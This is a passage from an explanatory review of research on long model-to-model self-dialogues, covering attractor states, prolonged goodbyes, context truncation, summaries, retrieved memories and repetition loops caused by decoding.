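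A constant distance from the opening also doesn't mean that the dialogue stays in one place. In embedding space, two stretches of dialogue that are both 0.192 from the opening can be as much as 0.69 from each other. To check for this, Kong and colleagues also measured the distance between neighbouring blocks of ten rounds. That distance remained limited too, which rules out large jumps from one block to the next but not a slow drift.

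Their cluster analysis provides some evidence about slow drift. For each model, they grouped the ten-round blocks by meaning and checked whether the groups matched separate runs or early, middle and late phases, using a score that is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The score for runs ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the five models, while the score for phases never exceeded 0.14. Blocks thus tended to resemble other blocks from their own run more than blocks from the same phase of another run.

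These dialogues tended to settle in a region early and stay there for long stretches, rather than follow a common timetable like Opus 4's movement from philosophy to gratitude to silence. The unit of analysis may be one reason, because a block of ten rounds with three speakers is about 30 turns, long enough to contain all three of Opus 4's stages. The analysis would miss such a quick progression because it would fall within the first block, from which Kong and colleagues measure distance.

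Long dialogues also remained recognisable by model, so narrowing within each dialogue did not bring the models to a shared endpoint. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on separate 200-round runs to identify which of five models had written a text, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It assigned the correct model a probability of 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.89 for Phi-4, 0.87 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.72 for GPT-4-mini, compared with 0.20 for a blind guess. GPT-4-mini became clearly identifiable only after about 300 rounds. These results extend Ko and Geiping's finding from 20 turns to thousands.

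In a separate comparison, however, all four models made fewer statements and asked more questions in the last 30 rounds than in the first 30. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 also became emotionally warmer, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. Dialogues can therefore become warmer without becoming spiritual.

The copies kept introducing new words throughout the 1,000 rounds, but the rate fell from 4.7 per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 per 100 in the last 200. Some growth is inevitable, because any long text eventually uses rare words for the first time. To estimate this effect, Kong and colleagues calculated how many new words would appear if a program drew each word at random, with the same overall frequencies as the dialogue. The program would still add 0.35 new words per 100 in the last 200 rounds, half the observed rate. A growing vocabulary is therefore weak evidence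 that new ideas are still appearing in a dialogue.

The early part of a run was a poor guide to its later distance from the opening. Kong and colleagues used the first 50 rounds, about 150 turns, to predict each model's late distance, and missed by 0.060 on average. The late distances of the 15 runs had a standard deviation of 0.056. If they were roughly normally distributed, predicting the overall average for every run would have missed by only about 0.045. Nobody can know that average before making the long runs, but the comparison suggests that the shape of the first 150 turns added little, and a 30-turn run contains far less information.

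### When a dialogue cannot end

Unlike people, who can leave when they run out of things to say, a model in most self-dialogues has to keep replying, even after both sides have said goodbye. The late turns can therefore fill with text that has more to do with the model's inability to end the conversation than with any subject.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes many conversations that end in prolonged goodbyes. For one model, elaborate goodbyes took up 9 to 15 of the 30 turns, and its messages shrank from paragraphs to sentences, then to single words and finally to punctuation. Another model repeated "Until then" and "The echo endures" for roughly its last 12 turns. In one ending, a copy observed that "we're both explaining why we're not responding... while responding." Henry Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes linked Claudes that also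 kept saying goodbye.

The share of turns that are farewells depends on when the experimenter stops the run. Suppose the first goodbye comes at turn 16 and every later turn is also a farewell. Farewells then make up 25% of a 20-turn run, 50% of a 30-turn run and 75% of a 60-turn run, although the model behaves identically in all three. The turn number of the first goodbye would be a better measure because it stays the same however long the run continues.

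Anthropic published excerpts from a conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview that continued after both had tried to end it. The copies discussed whether their uncertainty about their own experience was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it together and then tried to finish. After they had traded handshake emojis for a while, one copy promised that if another symbol came, it would let that be the last word. The other sent a handshake and agreed that this was the end. The first copy then sent a turtle emoji. The software had asked it for another message, and a single emoji was about as close as it could get to sending nothing.

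Blank messages may have the same cause. In the attractor post, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that they had found "the natural end", said goodbye and exchanged several empty messages. One of them then pointed out that exchanging silence was only the final form of the loop, and both said goodbye again. Because they followed a goodbye, the blank messages look more like attempts to end the conversation than like meditation, which is how someone who saw only those messages might describe them.

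This sort of decline can also happen without a second model. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly sent only "hi". For about seven turns, the model acknowledged the pattern and expressed some confusion. It then began writing fun facts, newsletters or serial stories about animals, which escalated over 50 to 100 turns, often towards a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi" of its own. A 30-turn run would have ended during the escalation, before the replies shrank. In an earlier informal test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned a user who did this that it would stop responding, then sent the text "[No response]".

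The same explanation might apply to Opus 4's spiritual stage, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The best support comes from the seven-turn conversations, where copies with an exit usually left before any spiritual language appeared. Because these conversations stopped at turn 7, they don't show what would have happened at turn 20. The copies might still have ended up talking about cosmic unity if they had continued. Knowing that they could leave may also have changed how they talked from the beginning.

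Two other results suggest that forced continuation is not the whole explanation. In the automated audits, the auditor was still pursuing its own goal, and the conversation in which Opus 4 went from darknet planning to Buddhist phrases does not look like a model trying to say goodbye. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' dialogues, the bliss probably set in before most conversations could have run out of things to discuss. These models could not end their conversations either, so neither result rules out an effect of forced continuation.

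To separate the explanations better, an experimenter could run the dialogue without an exit until turn 30 and then let either copy end it. If copies in the spiritual stage left at once, the stage would appear to result from being unable to stop. If they stayed, something in the exchange itself would be sustaining it. The offer to exit should be worded neutrally, unlike the descriptions of Zhang's exit tools. The program could also respond to the first goodbye by introducing a new subject, which would show whether the copies had exhausted one topic or could no longer sustain any.

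The last message can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a run stops partway through an exchange. A commenter on the attractor post pointed out that one dialogue between copies of Opus 4.5 ended with a question. One copy had claimed to have been a human facilitator all along, and the other asked, "What would be useful to you, now?" The conversation would have continued if the program had not stopped at turn 30, so the claim may have been a passing slip rather than an end state.

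Readers of the post also wondered whether end states reveal a model's preferences, since no user steers the conversation. One commenter was unsure, because small local tendencies can lead a dialogue to a place the model would not choose on reflection, much as a person who is already full may finish a bowl of potato chips. Forcing the model to continue adds to that doubt, because Opus 4 most often chose to stop when it had the choice, and a run with no way to exit cannot record that choice.

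## What the models still see: full history, truncation, summaries and retrieved memories

A model writing turn 200 of a dialogue may not see all 199 earlier turns. Chat models keep no record between messages, so for each new turn the experimenter's program has to send the full conversation, part of it, or a substitute such as a summary.

An ordinary run fits in the context window of a model like GPT-5.2, but experimenters still shorten the history because many small open models have much smaller windows and resending a growing transcript is expensive. Over 1,000 messages of 300 tokens each, sending the full history every time adds up to about 150 million tokens, while sending at most the last 25 messages adds up to about 7 million.

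### Four ways to build the next input

Programs for long conversations use four main methods:

- Full transcript: the program sends every message so far.
- Truncation: the program deletes the oldest text until the rest fits. In *DiaLong* (2026), a benchmark of models' memory for long dialogues, a 5,000-token dialogue loses its first 1,000 tokens to fit a 4,000-token window.
- Summary plus recent messages: a model condenses the older messages, and the program sends this summary with the latest ones. Developers of AI agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, call this compaction. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, it has become increasingly common.
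- Retrieval plus recent messages: the program stores all messages in a database, searches it for old messages relevant to the current exchange, and sends those with the latest ones.

Suppose a model has an 8,000-token window and every message is 300 tokens long. The window can hold 26 messages, including the one being written. They take up 7,800 tokens and leave 200 for the system prompt and the opening prompt. With message 27, the messages alone would take up 8,100 tokens. If the program deletes the oldest text first and protects only the system prompt, it deletes the opening prompt and then message 1.

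The opening prompt still influences the dialogue indirectly for another 25 messages, because the window includes messages written with the prompt in view. A model writing message 52 sees only messages 27 to 51, which were all written without the prompt in view. From then on, the original subject stays in the dialogue only if the models keep bringing it up.

An experimenter can avoid this by pinning the opening prompt, so that the program always keeps it and deletes the oldest of the later messages instead. As a side effect, the model at message 200 sees an invitation to start a conversation, followed directly by message 175. In a program like Henry Zhang's, where only copy A receives the opening message, pinning would affect only that copy.

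For the summary method, suppose the program summarises whenever the text reaches 90% of the window, keeping the last eight messages as they are and condensing the rest into 500 tokens. The first summary comes after message 24 and a new one follows every 15 messages, so a run of 200 messages has 12 summaries. The table shows what a model about to write message 100 would see under each method.

| Method | Text in the context | Opening prompt | Main risk |
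|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Messages 1–99 (29,700 tokens, so it needs a larger window) | Present | Every earlier repetition is still there to copy. |
| Truncation | Messages 75–99 | Gone since message 27, unless pinned | The original subject disappears. |
| Summary plus recent | A summary of messages 1–91, then messages 92–99 | Present only if the summary mentions it | The summary's omissions and errors replace what happened. |
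| Retrieval plus recent | For example, ten older messages, then messages 90–99 | Present only if the search finds it | The search favours messages on the current subject. |

### What a long history preserves and what it feeds

A longer history can prevent convergence on the models' usual themes by preserving the original subject. But it also gives the models more of their own text to copy, which can strengthen a loop.

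*From Signals to Structure* (2026) had models play a signalling game in which they had to develop shared conventions over 200 rounds. In the version with the larger code, models that saw only the last 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds reached accuracies of 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52 late in the game. Models that could also keep notes on a scratchpad reached 0.94 with a 10-round window. These figures come from a single random seed, but they suggest that a short permanent note can preserve more than a much longer window.

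Truncation may also favour repetition, even if neither model has a special tendency to copy. In the 8,000-token example, a subject stays in the window only if one of the models mentions it at least once every 25 messages. After it drops out, it returns only if a model produces it afresh.

Models do tend to favor the continuation that has been most common so far in a transcript. Kong and colleagues had Llama 3 8B read transcripts of multi-model dialogues and looked at tokens that had already appeared with more than one successor. In a dialogue about climbing, for example, "different" might usually have been followed by "scale" and sometimes by "rules". Across 759 such cases, the usual successor was the model's top prediction 61% of the time, and its score exceeded those of the alternatives by 3.92 on average. Under softmax, that margin gives odds of about 50 to 1 at T = 1 and 2,500 to 1 at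 T = 0.5.

Copying probably doesn't explain all of this margin. The usual successor may simply be more natural, as "York" is after "New", in which case it would be more likely even if the model had not seen the dialogue. Kong and colleagues also found attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token influences the next one, that gave more weight to places where the usual successor had occurred. The margin was larger when this weighting was stronger, which supports copying as a partial cause.

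Models can copy a manner of speaking as well as a phrase. Ko and Geiping compared the first and last turns of seven selected debates between copies of the same model. By the last turn, Nemotron's expressions of certainty had become repeated slogans, and GPT-4.1 nano was using a fixed template to paraphrase its partner. In the Gemini and GPT-4o mini debates, the two copies began by validating each other and ended in loops of mutual affirmation. Ko and Geiping chose these debates as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

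Deleting old text that may be feeding repetition can help one model stop repeating itself but make another less likely to stop. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested this on models that repeatedly revised a text to meet requirements such as a sentence length. When a model had begun to repeat an output, the researchers either kept the full history or reset it. On the sentence-length tasks, resetting raised the rate of escape from repetition by 33 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B but lowered it by 32 points for Qwen3 14B.

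Qwen's result is partly explained by outputs that had already repeated at the first revision. In those cases, a reset restored the prompt that had led to the repetition. When the researchers excluded them, the direction of Qwen's effect reversed. Similarly, in a self-dialogue, deleting everything except a pinned opening prompt might end a loop, but it might also lead the models back into it.

How much the history matters also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), researchers held therapy-style interviews with chatbots and counted recurring motifs in the answers. The chatbots saw either the whole interview or each question on its own. Over a complete session, the motif score without the history was still 96% as high as with it, although motifs accumulated faster with the history, by 0.08 per turn. The interview questions came from outside and could evoke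 the motifs by themselves. A self-dialogue has no such questions, so a model responds almost entirely to the conversation so far, and removing that history should have a larger effect.

### Dialogues that see only the last message

A dialogue can loop even when the models see almost no history. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base 2407 (12 billion parameters) to Llama 2 13B and let each model read only the other's latest message. Both are base models and received no instructions. The researchers sampled at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95 and capped each message at 50 tokens.

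Maiti and colleagues made 50 runs, each from a different opening sentence. Ten sentences each came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list that GPT-4o had written. They count two messages as one turn, so their 25 turns are 50 messages. By their reading of the transcripts, 35 of the 50 runs fell into repetition. The repetition began early in some runs and only in the last few turns in others. With 50 runs, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

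One run opened with a sentence about train stations at night. The models moved on to journeys and then to coffee shops, until one of them wrote "I like to go to the local grocery store" and repeated the sentence with the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. A loop like this can survive without a transcript because a 50-token message has room for about five such sentences, enough to contain the repeating pattern. The cap often cut a message off mid-sentence, and the next model continued from there.

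The other 15 runs did not loop, but some lost their subject completely, and a few changed abruptly to computer code, lists or numbers. The models saw only the latest message, which in the Markov-chain account is the chain's entire state, so nothing could bring these dialogues back to the opening sentence.

Maiti and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a full transcript, so their result does not show whether more history would have produced more or fewer loops. The low temperature, the top-p cut and the use of base models, which are not trained to answer messages, probably also favoured repetition. The experiment shows that loops can form without a long history, but the 70% figure is a poor estimate for chat models at T = 1.

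### Short and long windows

To find the effect of history length, an experimenter has to vary it while everything else stays the same. The most direct attempt is an informal one. The anonymous author of an undated web post, *Attention Is Mutual*, ran SmolLM-135M in a loop on its own output for 100,000 tokens at a time. The model has 135 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 2 13B. The author varied the temperature and the context length together, and described three context lengths at T = 0.5:

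| Context length | What happened at T = 0.5 | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | The text kept wandering, with frequent escapes from repetition, for all 100,000 tokens. | about 0.3–0.6 bits |
| 128 tokens | The text stayed close to repetition for about 45,000 tokens and then sank further. | about 0.1–0.3 bits at first |
| 256 tokens | The text froze by token 15,000 and never recovered. | near zero |

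A frozen run repeated a line such as "Ethnomusicology is the study of music". A longer context might make such repetition harder to break because it holds more copies of the line. If the sentence takes ten tokens, a 64-token context has room for six copies and a 256-token context for 25. A burst of 16 unusual tokens would then replace a quarter of the shorter context but only 6% of the longer one, where most of the copies would remain and could lead the model to repeat the line again.

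The effect is large if the measurements are right. The 256-token run froze after about 60 windows of text, while the 64-token run produced more than 1,500 windows without freezing. The author suspects that a short context only delays the freeze, but didn't run the model long enough to test this.

At a fixed context length, the text collapsed at temperatures of 0.6 or below, varied most between about 0.8 and 1, and turned to noise at 1.5 or above. The three context lengths in the table were all tested at 0.6 or below, so the results show little about how much a longer history matters at a temperature of 1, which many self-dialogues use.

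All of this evidence is weak because the post is not peer-reviewed, the model is tiny, and it was continuing its own text rather than answering a partner. The author warns that the pattern might not hold in larger models. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a larger text model or with a self-dialogue.

The 64-token SmolLM run repeated itself much of the time but kept escaping. Maiti and colleagues' models also looped, although each saw only about 50 tokens. Their runs contain at most 2,500 tokens each, which may be too few to see an escape, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

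A larger study, *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial test using five speech models that listen and speak at the same time. These models produce a token for every short slice of time, even while only listening, so their context windows fill within minutes. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, use a four-minute sliding window and discard the oldest slice as each new one arrives. The other three keep everything until their context is full.

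In one test, the researchers played each model one side of 40 recorded human conversations, for up to an hour each. Both kinds of model broke down:

| Model | History | Longest run | Repetition | Long silence | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Sliding window | 60 minutes | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| PersonaPlex | Sliding window | 60 minutes | 90% | 85% | 100% |
| BayLing-Duplex | Everything | 17.5 minutes | 55% | 100% | 90% |

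The rates of different models are not directly comparable because the runs differed in length. In a second test, closer to a self-dialogue, the partner was the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a synthetic voice. Moshi and PersonaPlex collapsed in this test too, and at least 97.5% of their sessions contained gibberish.

Kim and colleagues then varied the length of the sliding window. With a longer window, silence and gibberish began later, at about 1.6 and 2.7 times the window's length respectively. When repetition began had no clear relationship to window length, so the result doesn't support the idea that a longer history brings repetition on sooner. But this result and the SmolLM post's could both be right, because the study measured when repetition began, and the post is mainly about whether a model stops repeating itself once it has started.

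Recent words did contribute to repetition in the speech models. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. A repetition penalty on words from the model's last 512 word tokens kept all 40 Moshi runs free of repetition.

The gibberish had a different cause. To save time, the software caches intermediate results for each token it has processed. The first entry is unusual because the model computes it with nothing before it. Judging by Moshi's public training code, each chunk of speech in training began with such an entry. A sliding window eventually discards it. When the researchers kept this one entry as the window slid, the gibberish disappeared in every run. The share of Moshi runs without repetition also rose from 35% to 90%, so some of the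 repetition came from the way the window slid rather than the words in it.

That failure is less likely in a self-dialogue that runs through a chat service. When an experimenter's program deletes old messages and sends the rest as a new request, the model processes the shortened text from the beginning, so there is always a proper first entry. A program that runs an open model locally and slides its cache could still have the problem. Two experiments that both keep the last 8,000 tokens may therefore differ in how likely the dialogue is to break down.

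### Retrieved memories

In the standard setup of Kong and colleagues, the program ranked older events by relevance to choose which to add to the recent rounds. In a separate condition, which they call "no memory", they switched off this retrieval, but the copies could still read the recent rounds. They tested this condition only on GPT-4-mini, at T = 0.9, in three runs of 200 rounds.

Without retrieval, the copies used a wider range of words, but both measures of semantic diversity fell. Cross-run diversity dropped by 0.178, from roughly 0.28, so separate dialogues became much more alike. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because each condition had only three runs. The comparison rests on three pairs of runs, and each run belongs to two of the pairs.

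The fall in cross-run diversity fits the earlier comparison between learners with and without memory, in which memory kept each run on its early theme. Without memory, each block of ten rounds may mix several themes, and such mixtures resemble each other both within a run and across runs. This would also explain why within-run diversity fell while the vocabulary grew. Kong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Counting how often the subject changed would be a good way to check it.

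If relevant memories hold a dialogue to its theme, more varied memories might loosen it. Kong and colleagues tried this with a different rule for choosing the memories, under the same token budget. The program proceeded as follows:

1. It divided the stored memories by age and gave 45% of the space to the last 4 rounds, 30% to those from 5 to 15 rounds ago and 25% to anything older.
2. It removed near-duplicates, and normally took at most one memory from any round.
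3. It grouped the remaining memories by topic and took one from each group first.
4. It filled the remaining space with memories that were relevant but unlike those already chosen.
5. If it had used a memory in two successive rounds, it blocked that memory for the next two.

The new rule did not produce a significant increase in either kind of diversity for any of the four models:

| Change with varied memories | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
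|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.033 | −0.034 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.031 | −0.193 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.004 | −0.122 |
| Phi-4 | −0.071 | −0.054 |

The cross-run falls for GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna are statistically significant. For GPT-4-mini, choosing more varied memories made separate dialogues more alike by about as much as removing retrieval did. Perhaps both changes weakened the steady reminder of each run's own subject. A varied selection can also contain only what the copies have already said, so if the whole dialogue stays within a few themes, the selection will too.

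Neither experiment isolates the effect of history length. Kong and colleagues did not compare retrieval with a complete transcript or vary the number of recent rounds. Their results show that the choice of old material can change how much separate runs differ, which is a reason to report the retrieval rule along with the temperature.

### Summaries as a second loop

In a dialogue with summaries, the models continue the conversation and a model periodically rewrites the earlier part of it. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so any bias in the rewriting can build up. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only a 28% chance of surviving all 12 summaries in the 200-message example.

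No published experiment appears to have tested summarization in a free self-dialogue, so the evidence comes from models that rewrite texts and from agents working on tasks.

Perez and colleagues studied rewriting in their telephone-game experiments, in which each model received only the previous model's text. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts, five times each, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then fitted a line to the value of a property, such as length, at the two ends of the chains:

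final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges to a fixed value, I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues treat as the position of an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s. For instance, with I = 400 characters and s = 0.2, the attractor is at 500 characters and its strength is 0.8. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 after one chain and to 520 after a second.

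Telling models to continue a text produced the strongest attractors, and telling them to rephrase it produced the weakest. Continuing is close to what models do in a self-dialogue, while summarising is closer to rephrasing. A single summary may therefore shift a dialogue less than the conversation between two summaries does. But the two shifts could go in different directions, and they depend on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts over a chain, whereas GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. Testing one summary is also not enough to choose a summariser. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step but much more toxic after nine steps.

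Perez and colleagues also varied the temperature for Llama 3 8B. Higher temperatures strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. The researchers suggest that temperature makes a restrictive instruction less restrictive. The result could also have another explanation, because their measure of attractor strength reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the final text no longer depends on the initial one. That happens if every chain ends at the same value, or if random changes have erased all trace of the initial text.

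The wording of the instruction can matter more than the model. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops with one small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, at T = 0.8. Both began with the same sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In one, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. The text changed little from step to step and settled into a stable group of similar sentences from about step 21. In the other, the model had to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea. Successive versions had little in common, and no stable group formed.

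Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls whether such a loop settles, but one run per prompt from one starting sentence is too little evidence to generalize. The second loop is also weak evidence about summaries, because the text was already a single sentence and the negation probably accounts for most of the loop's behavior. The contrast does show that two instructions can lead the same model at the same temperature to very different outcomes, and a summary prompt is an instruction applied repeatedly.

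Summaries can omit rules that an agent is still supposed to follow. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules appeared only in the first message, so once a summary replaced that message, an agent could see only the rules that the summary repeated. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

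Once a rule is missing from one summary, the next has nothing to restore it from, so losses accumulate. Part of the rise may instead come from differences between models, which ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and did not summarise equally often. If the models that omitted more rules produced more of the late summaries, the average would rise even if no single run got worse.

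Salle and colleagues checked whether 269 instructions from real coding sessions with human users appeared in the next summary. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model summarises what it needs in order to continue. An opening prompt such as "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want" is about how to work, so it belongs to a type that summaries often omit.

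The agents' scores mostly held up despite these losses. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, starting the summaries earlier or later made no measurable difference. The agents could reread their own files and recover most of what a summary had left out. A self-dialogue normally has no files, so whatever is missing from the summary and the recent messages is lost unless the program lets the models access the transcript. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect an error from the shortened text alone. Experimenters therefore need to save each summary along with the full transcript.

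A summary could also introduce a new theme. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. After the summary, an agent cannot distinguish a plan it made up earlier from an established fact. A free conversation may contain no decisions, but a model told to list decisions will probably list some anyway. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that had been chatting about climbing might then read that they had agreed on a plan for comparing gym grades. If they then started discussing procedure, that would look like the model's own habit, even though the summary prompt had encouraged it.

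The summariser also adds settings to the experiment. It can be one of the speakers or a third model, and it has its own temperature, which stayed at 0.2 in Li's simulated life stories. Salle and colleagues found that summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score on one benchmark but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), summaries become less stable in length and content as the source text grows. In a long self-dialogue, this instability could make separate runs diverge for reasons that have little to do with the speakers.

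Summaries can also help. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions over 100 turns. Given the full dialogue, they answered about 60% of the questions correctly at the start but about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. Given a verified summary of the current state instead, they answered between 82% and 86% of the easy questions correctly from turn 21 onward. This benefit may not carry over to open-ended conversations, because they have no correct state to verify a summary against.

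An experimenter could measure the effect of summaries by letting a dialogue with full history enter a loop, then continuing it in four versions: with the full transcript, with the last eight messages, with a summary and the last eight messages, and with the summary alone. If the loop ended only in the summary-only version, the wording of the recent messages was probably sustaining it. If that version stayed on the same subject but used new words, the summary had preserved the subject without the repetition. Repeating each version several times with different random draws would show whether the difference exceeds chance.

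## Telling a shared theme from repetition caused by decoding

The part of a conversation that the models can still see includes their own earlier wording, and each repetition of a sentence makes another more likely. A dialogue can therefore end on one subject either because the models favour it or because they kept repeating one sentence about it that happened to be sampled. These two cases can look the same in a single transcript.

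### How a sentence reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues noticed the effect in GPT-2's loops, and *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured it. In "I love oranges. I love", the word "oranges" has already followed "I love" once, so a model can guess the next word by copying. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times in a row and recorded the probability a model gave the words at each repetition.

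After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words were more probable than when they first appeared, even in the random strings. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetition, then levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often. Random sampling reduces looping because it writes less probable sentences and doesn't always choose the word that would continue the repetition.

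A loop can be likely over a whole run even if a first repetition is rare. Suppose a line has a 10% chance of being repeated once, a 40% chance of being repeated again after that, and an 80% chance of being repeated a third time. Each new line then has a 3.2% chance of being repeated three times, and the chance that this happens to at least one of 30 different lines is about 62%. The turn at which the loop starts would vary widely from run to run, as it did for Maiti and colleagues.

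Xu and colleagues forced the first repetitions, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model starts a loop by itself. They also used a small model trained only on Wikipedia. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several newer instruction-following models, but severe looping in reasoning models, whose training examples include a lot of backtracking and rechecking. The instruction-following models may still loop in a self-dialogue, because the partner can supply the first repetition.

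The source of the tendency to repeat is less clear. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts an explanation based on repetition in the training text with one based on copying circuits inside the trained network. The two overlap because repetition in the training text affects whether the circuits form. In both, the tendency is part of the model, and decoding settings only affect how often it shows.

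Some loops may start without any earlier repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fallback that appears very early in training, in which the model's attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. This could be happening when a run suddenly fills with blank lines or dashes, in which case the earlier subject of the dialogue would explain little about the loop.

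### Copying and rare words in long dialogues

Llama 3 8B predicted next tokens in the dialogues of Kong and colleagues. In 61% of cases, its top prediction was the token that had most often followed the current one so far, and in 84% that token was among its top ten.

To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers gave Llama a string of random tokens twice in a row. When a token appeared for the second time, some attention heads, known as induction heads, attended to whatever had followed it the first time. On the dialogue transcripts, the four strongest induction heads gave 21.4% of their attention to places where the usual successor had occurred, compared with 12.9% for places with a different successor. This preference grew slightly over the dialogue (p = 0.038).

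Llama did not write these transcripts, so the analysis shows what Llama would tend to copy from them but doesn't establish that copying caused the dialogues to narrow. A stronger test would switch off the induction heads in a participating model and see whether its dialogues still narrowed.

Kong and colleagues also took the most common and the rarest words from the first 40 rounds, each group making up 10% of the text, and checked when each word last appeared. Of the common words, 92.2% were still in use in the last ten of the 200 rounds, compared with only 17.4% of the rare words. The researchers interpret this as a gradual loss of unlikely vocabulary, consistent with a process that favours already frequent words.

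Much of that gap would arise without any such process. If a word that occurs once in 40 rounds kept the same frequency, it would appear in about 22% of ten-round blocks, which is close to the reported 17.4%. The survival analysis has no such baseline, although the same researchers calculated one for vocabulary growth. The evidence for copying is therefore stronger than the evidence that rare words die out.

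### Four combinations of loop and theme

Because a loop and a shared theme can occur separately, there are four cases:

| | Separate runs share a theme | Separate runs have different themes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording repeats | At one stage of OLMo's training, runs became loops of empty offers of help. The model may favour this theme, or it may just be what the loops happened to contain. | After retraining by Kong and colleagues, Qwen-7B repeated a different nonsense string in each run. The content of such a loop reveals little about the model. |
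| Wording keeps changing | Copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness in nearly every run, at first in varied language. A loop cannot explain this, so the cause must lie in the model or the prompt. | At a later stage of training, OLMo wrote programming tutorials in one run and a fantasy story in another. At this length, there is no sign of convergence. |

A single run can't be placed in this table, because a shared theme shows up only across runs. A run can also change cells as it gets longer, as Opus 4's dialogues did when they moved from varied talk about consciousness to strings of emoji. Researchers should therefore classify stretches of dialogue instead of whole transcripts. The top-left cell is the hardest to interpret, and most of the tests below are meant for it.

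### Three explanations for a shared theme

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, attributes Claude's spiritual conversations to a small bias that accumulates. Alexander compares them with an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture and fed each copy back in. After many rounds, different starting pictures had turned into caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects a slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one image. Similarly, Anthropic may have trained Claude to be compassionate and open-minded and ended up with a character that is "kind of a hippie". This would not be noticeable in one answer about flatworm genetics, but it would become so over a long conversation with no other subject.

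The simplest version of this idea doesn't easily explain the speed of the change. Suppose a message's spiritual content runs from 0 to 1, and each message keeps 99% of the previous level and adds 0.01. The level would eventually approach 1, but it would be only 0.26 after 30 turns and take about 300 turns to reach 0.95. Most of Opus 4's conversations reached that level within 30 turns. The bias would have to be larger, or each model would have to intensify what it received, which is how Ko and Geiping describe the idea. An increase of 10% per turn would multiply a small tendency by about 17 over 30 turns.

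A second explanation, proposed on LessWrong, is that the theme is a side effect of falling entropy. Training teaches a model to reduce its prediction error. As two copies grow more alike in topic and tone, each message leaves fewer plausible replies, until only repetition or silence remains. On this view, spiritual language appears along the way because people's writing ties it closely to unity and completeness. Many of Opus 4's most common words, such as "always" and "eternal", leave little to add.

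An advantage of this explanation is that it addresses the silence. An interviewer had objected to the feedback idea, arguing that a self-reinforcing process should produce more text, not less. But the inability to end the conversation could also explain the silence, and the argument from training has a gap, because low training error gives no reason to expect entropy to fall during a conversation. A model that minimised its prediction error perfectly would match the probabilities of its training text, so sampling it at T = 1 would produce text just as unpredictable.

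The entropy account also does not easily explain why endings vary. On that account, models should approach silence in similar ways, because all large models learn from similar human writing. In experiments by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, several models reached bliss, but GPT-5.2 drifted into procedure. Anthropic found no blissful endings from the 4.5 generation of Claude onward.

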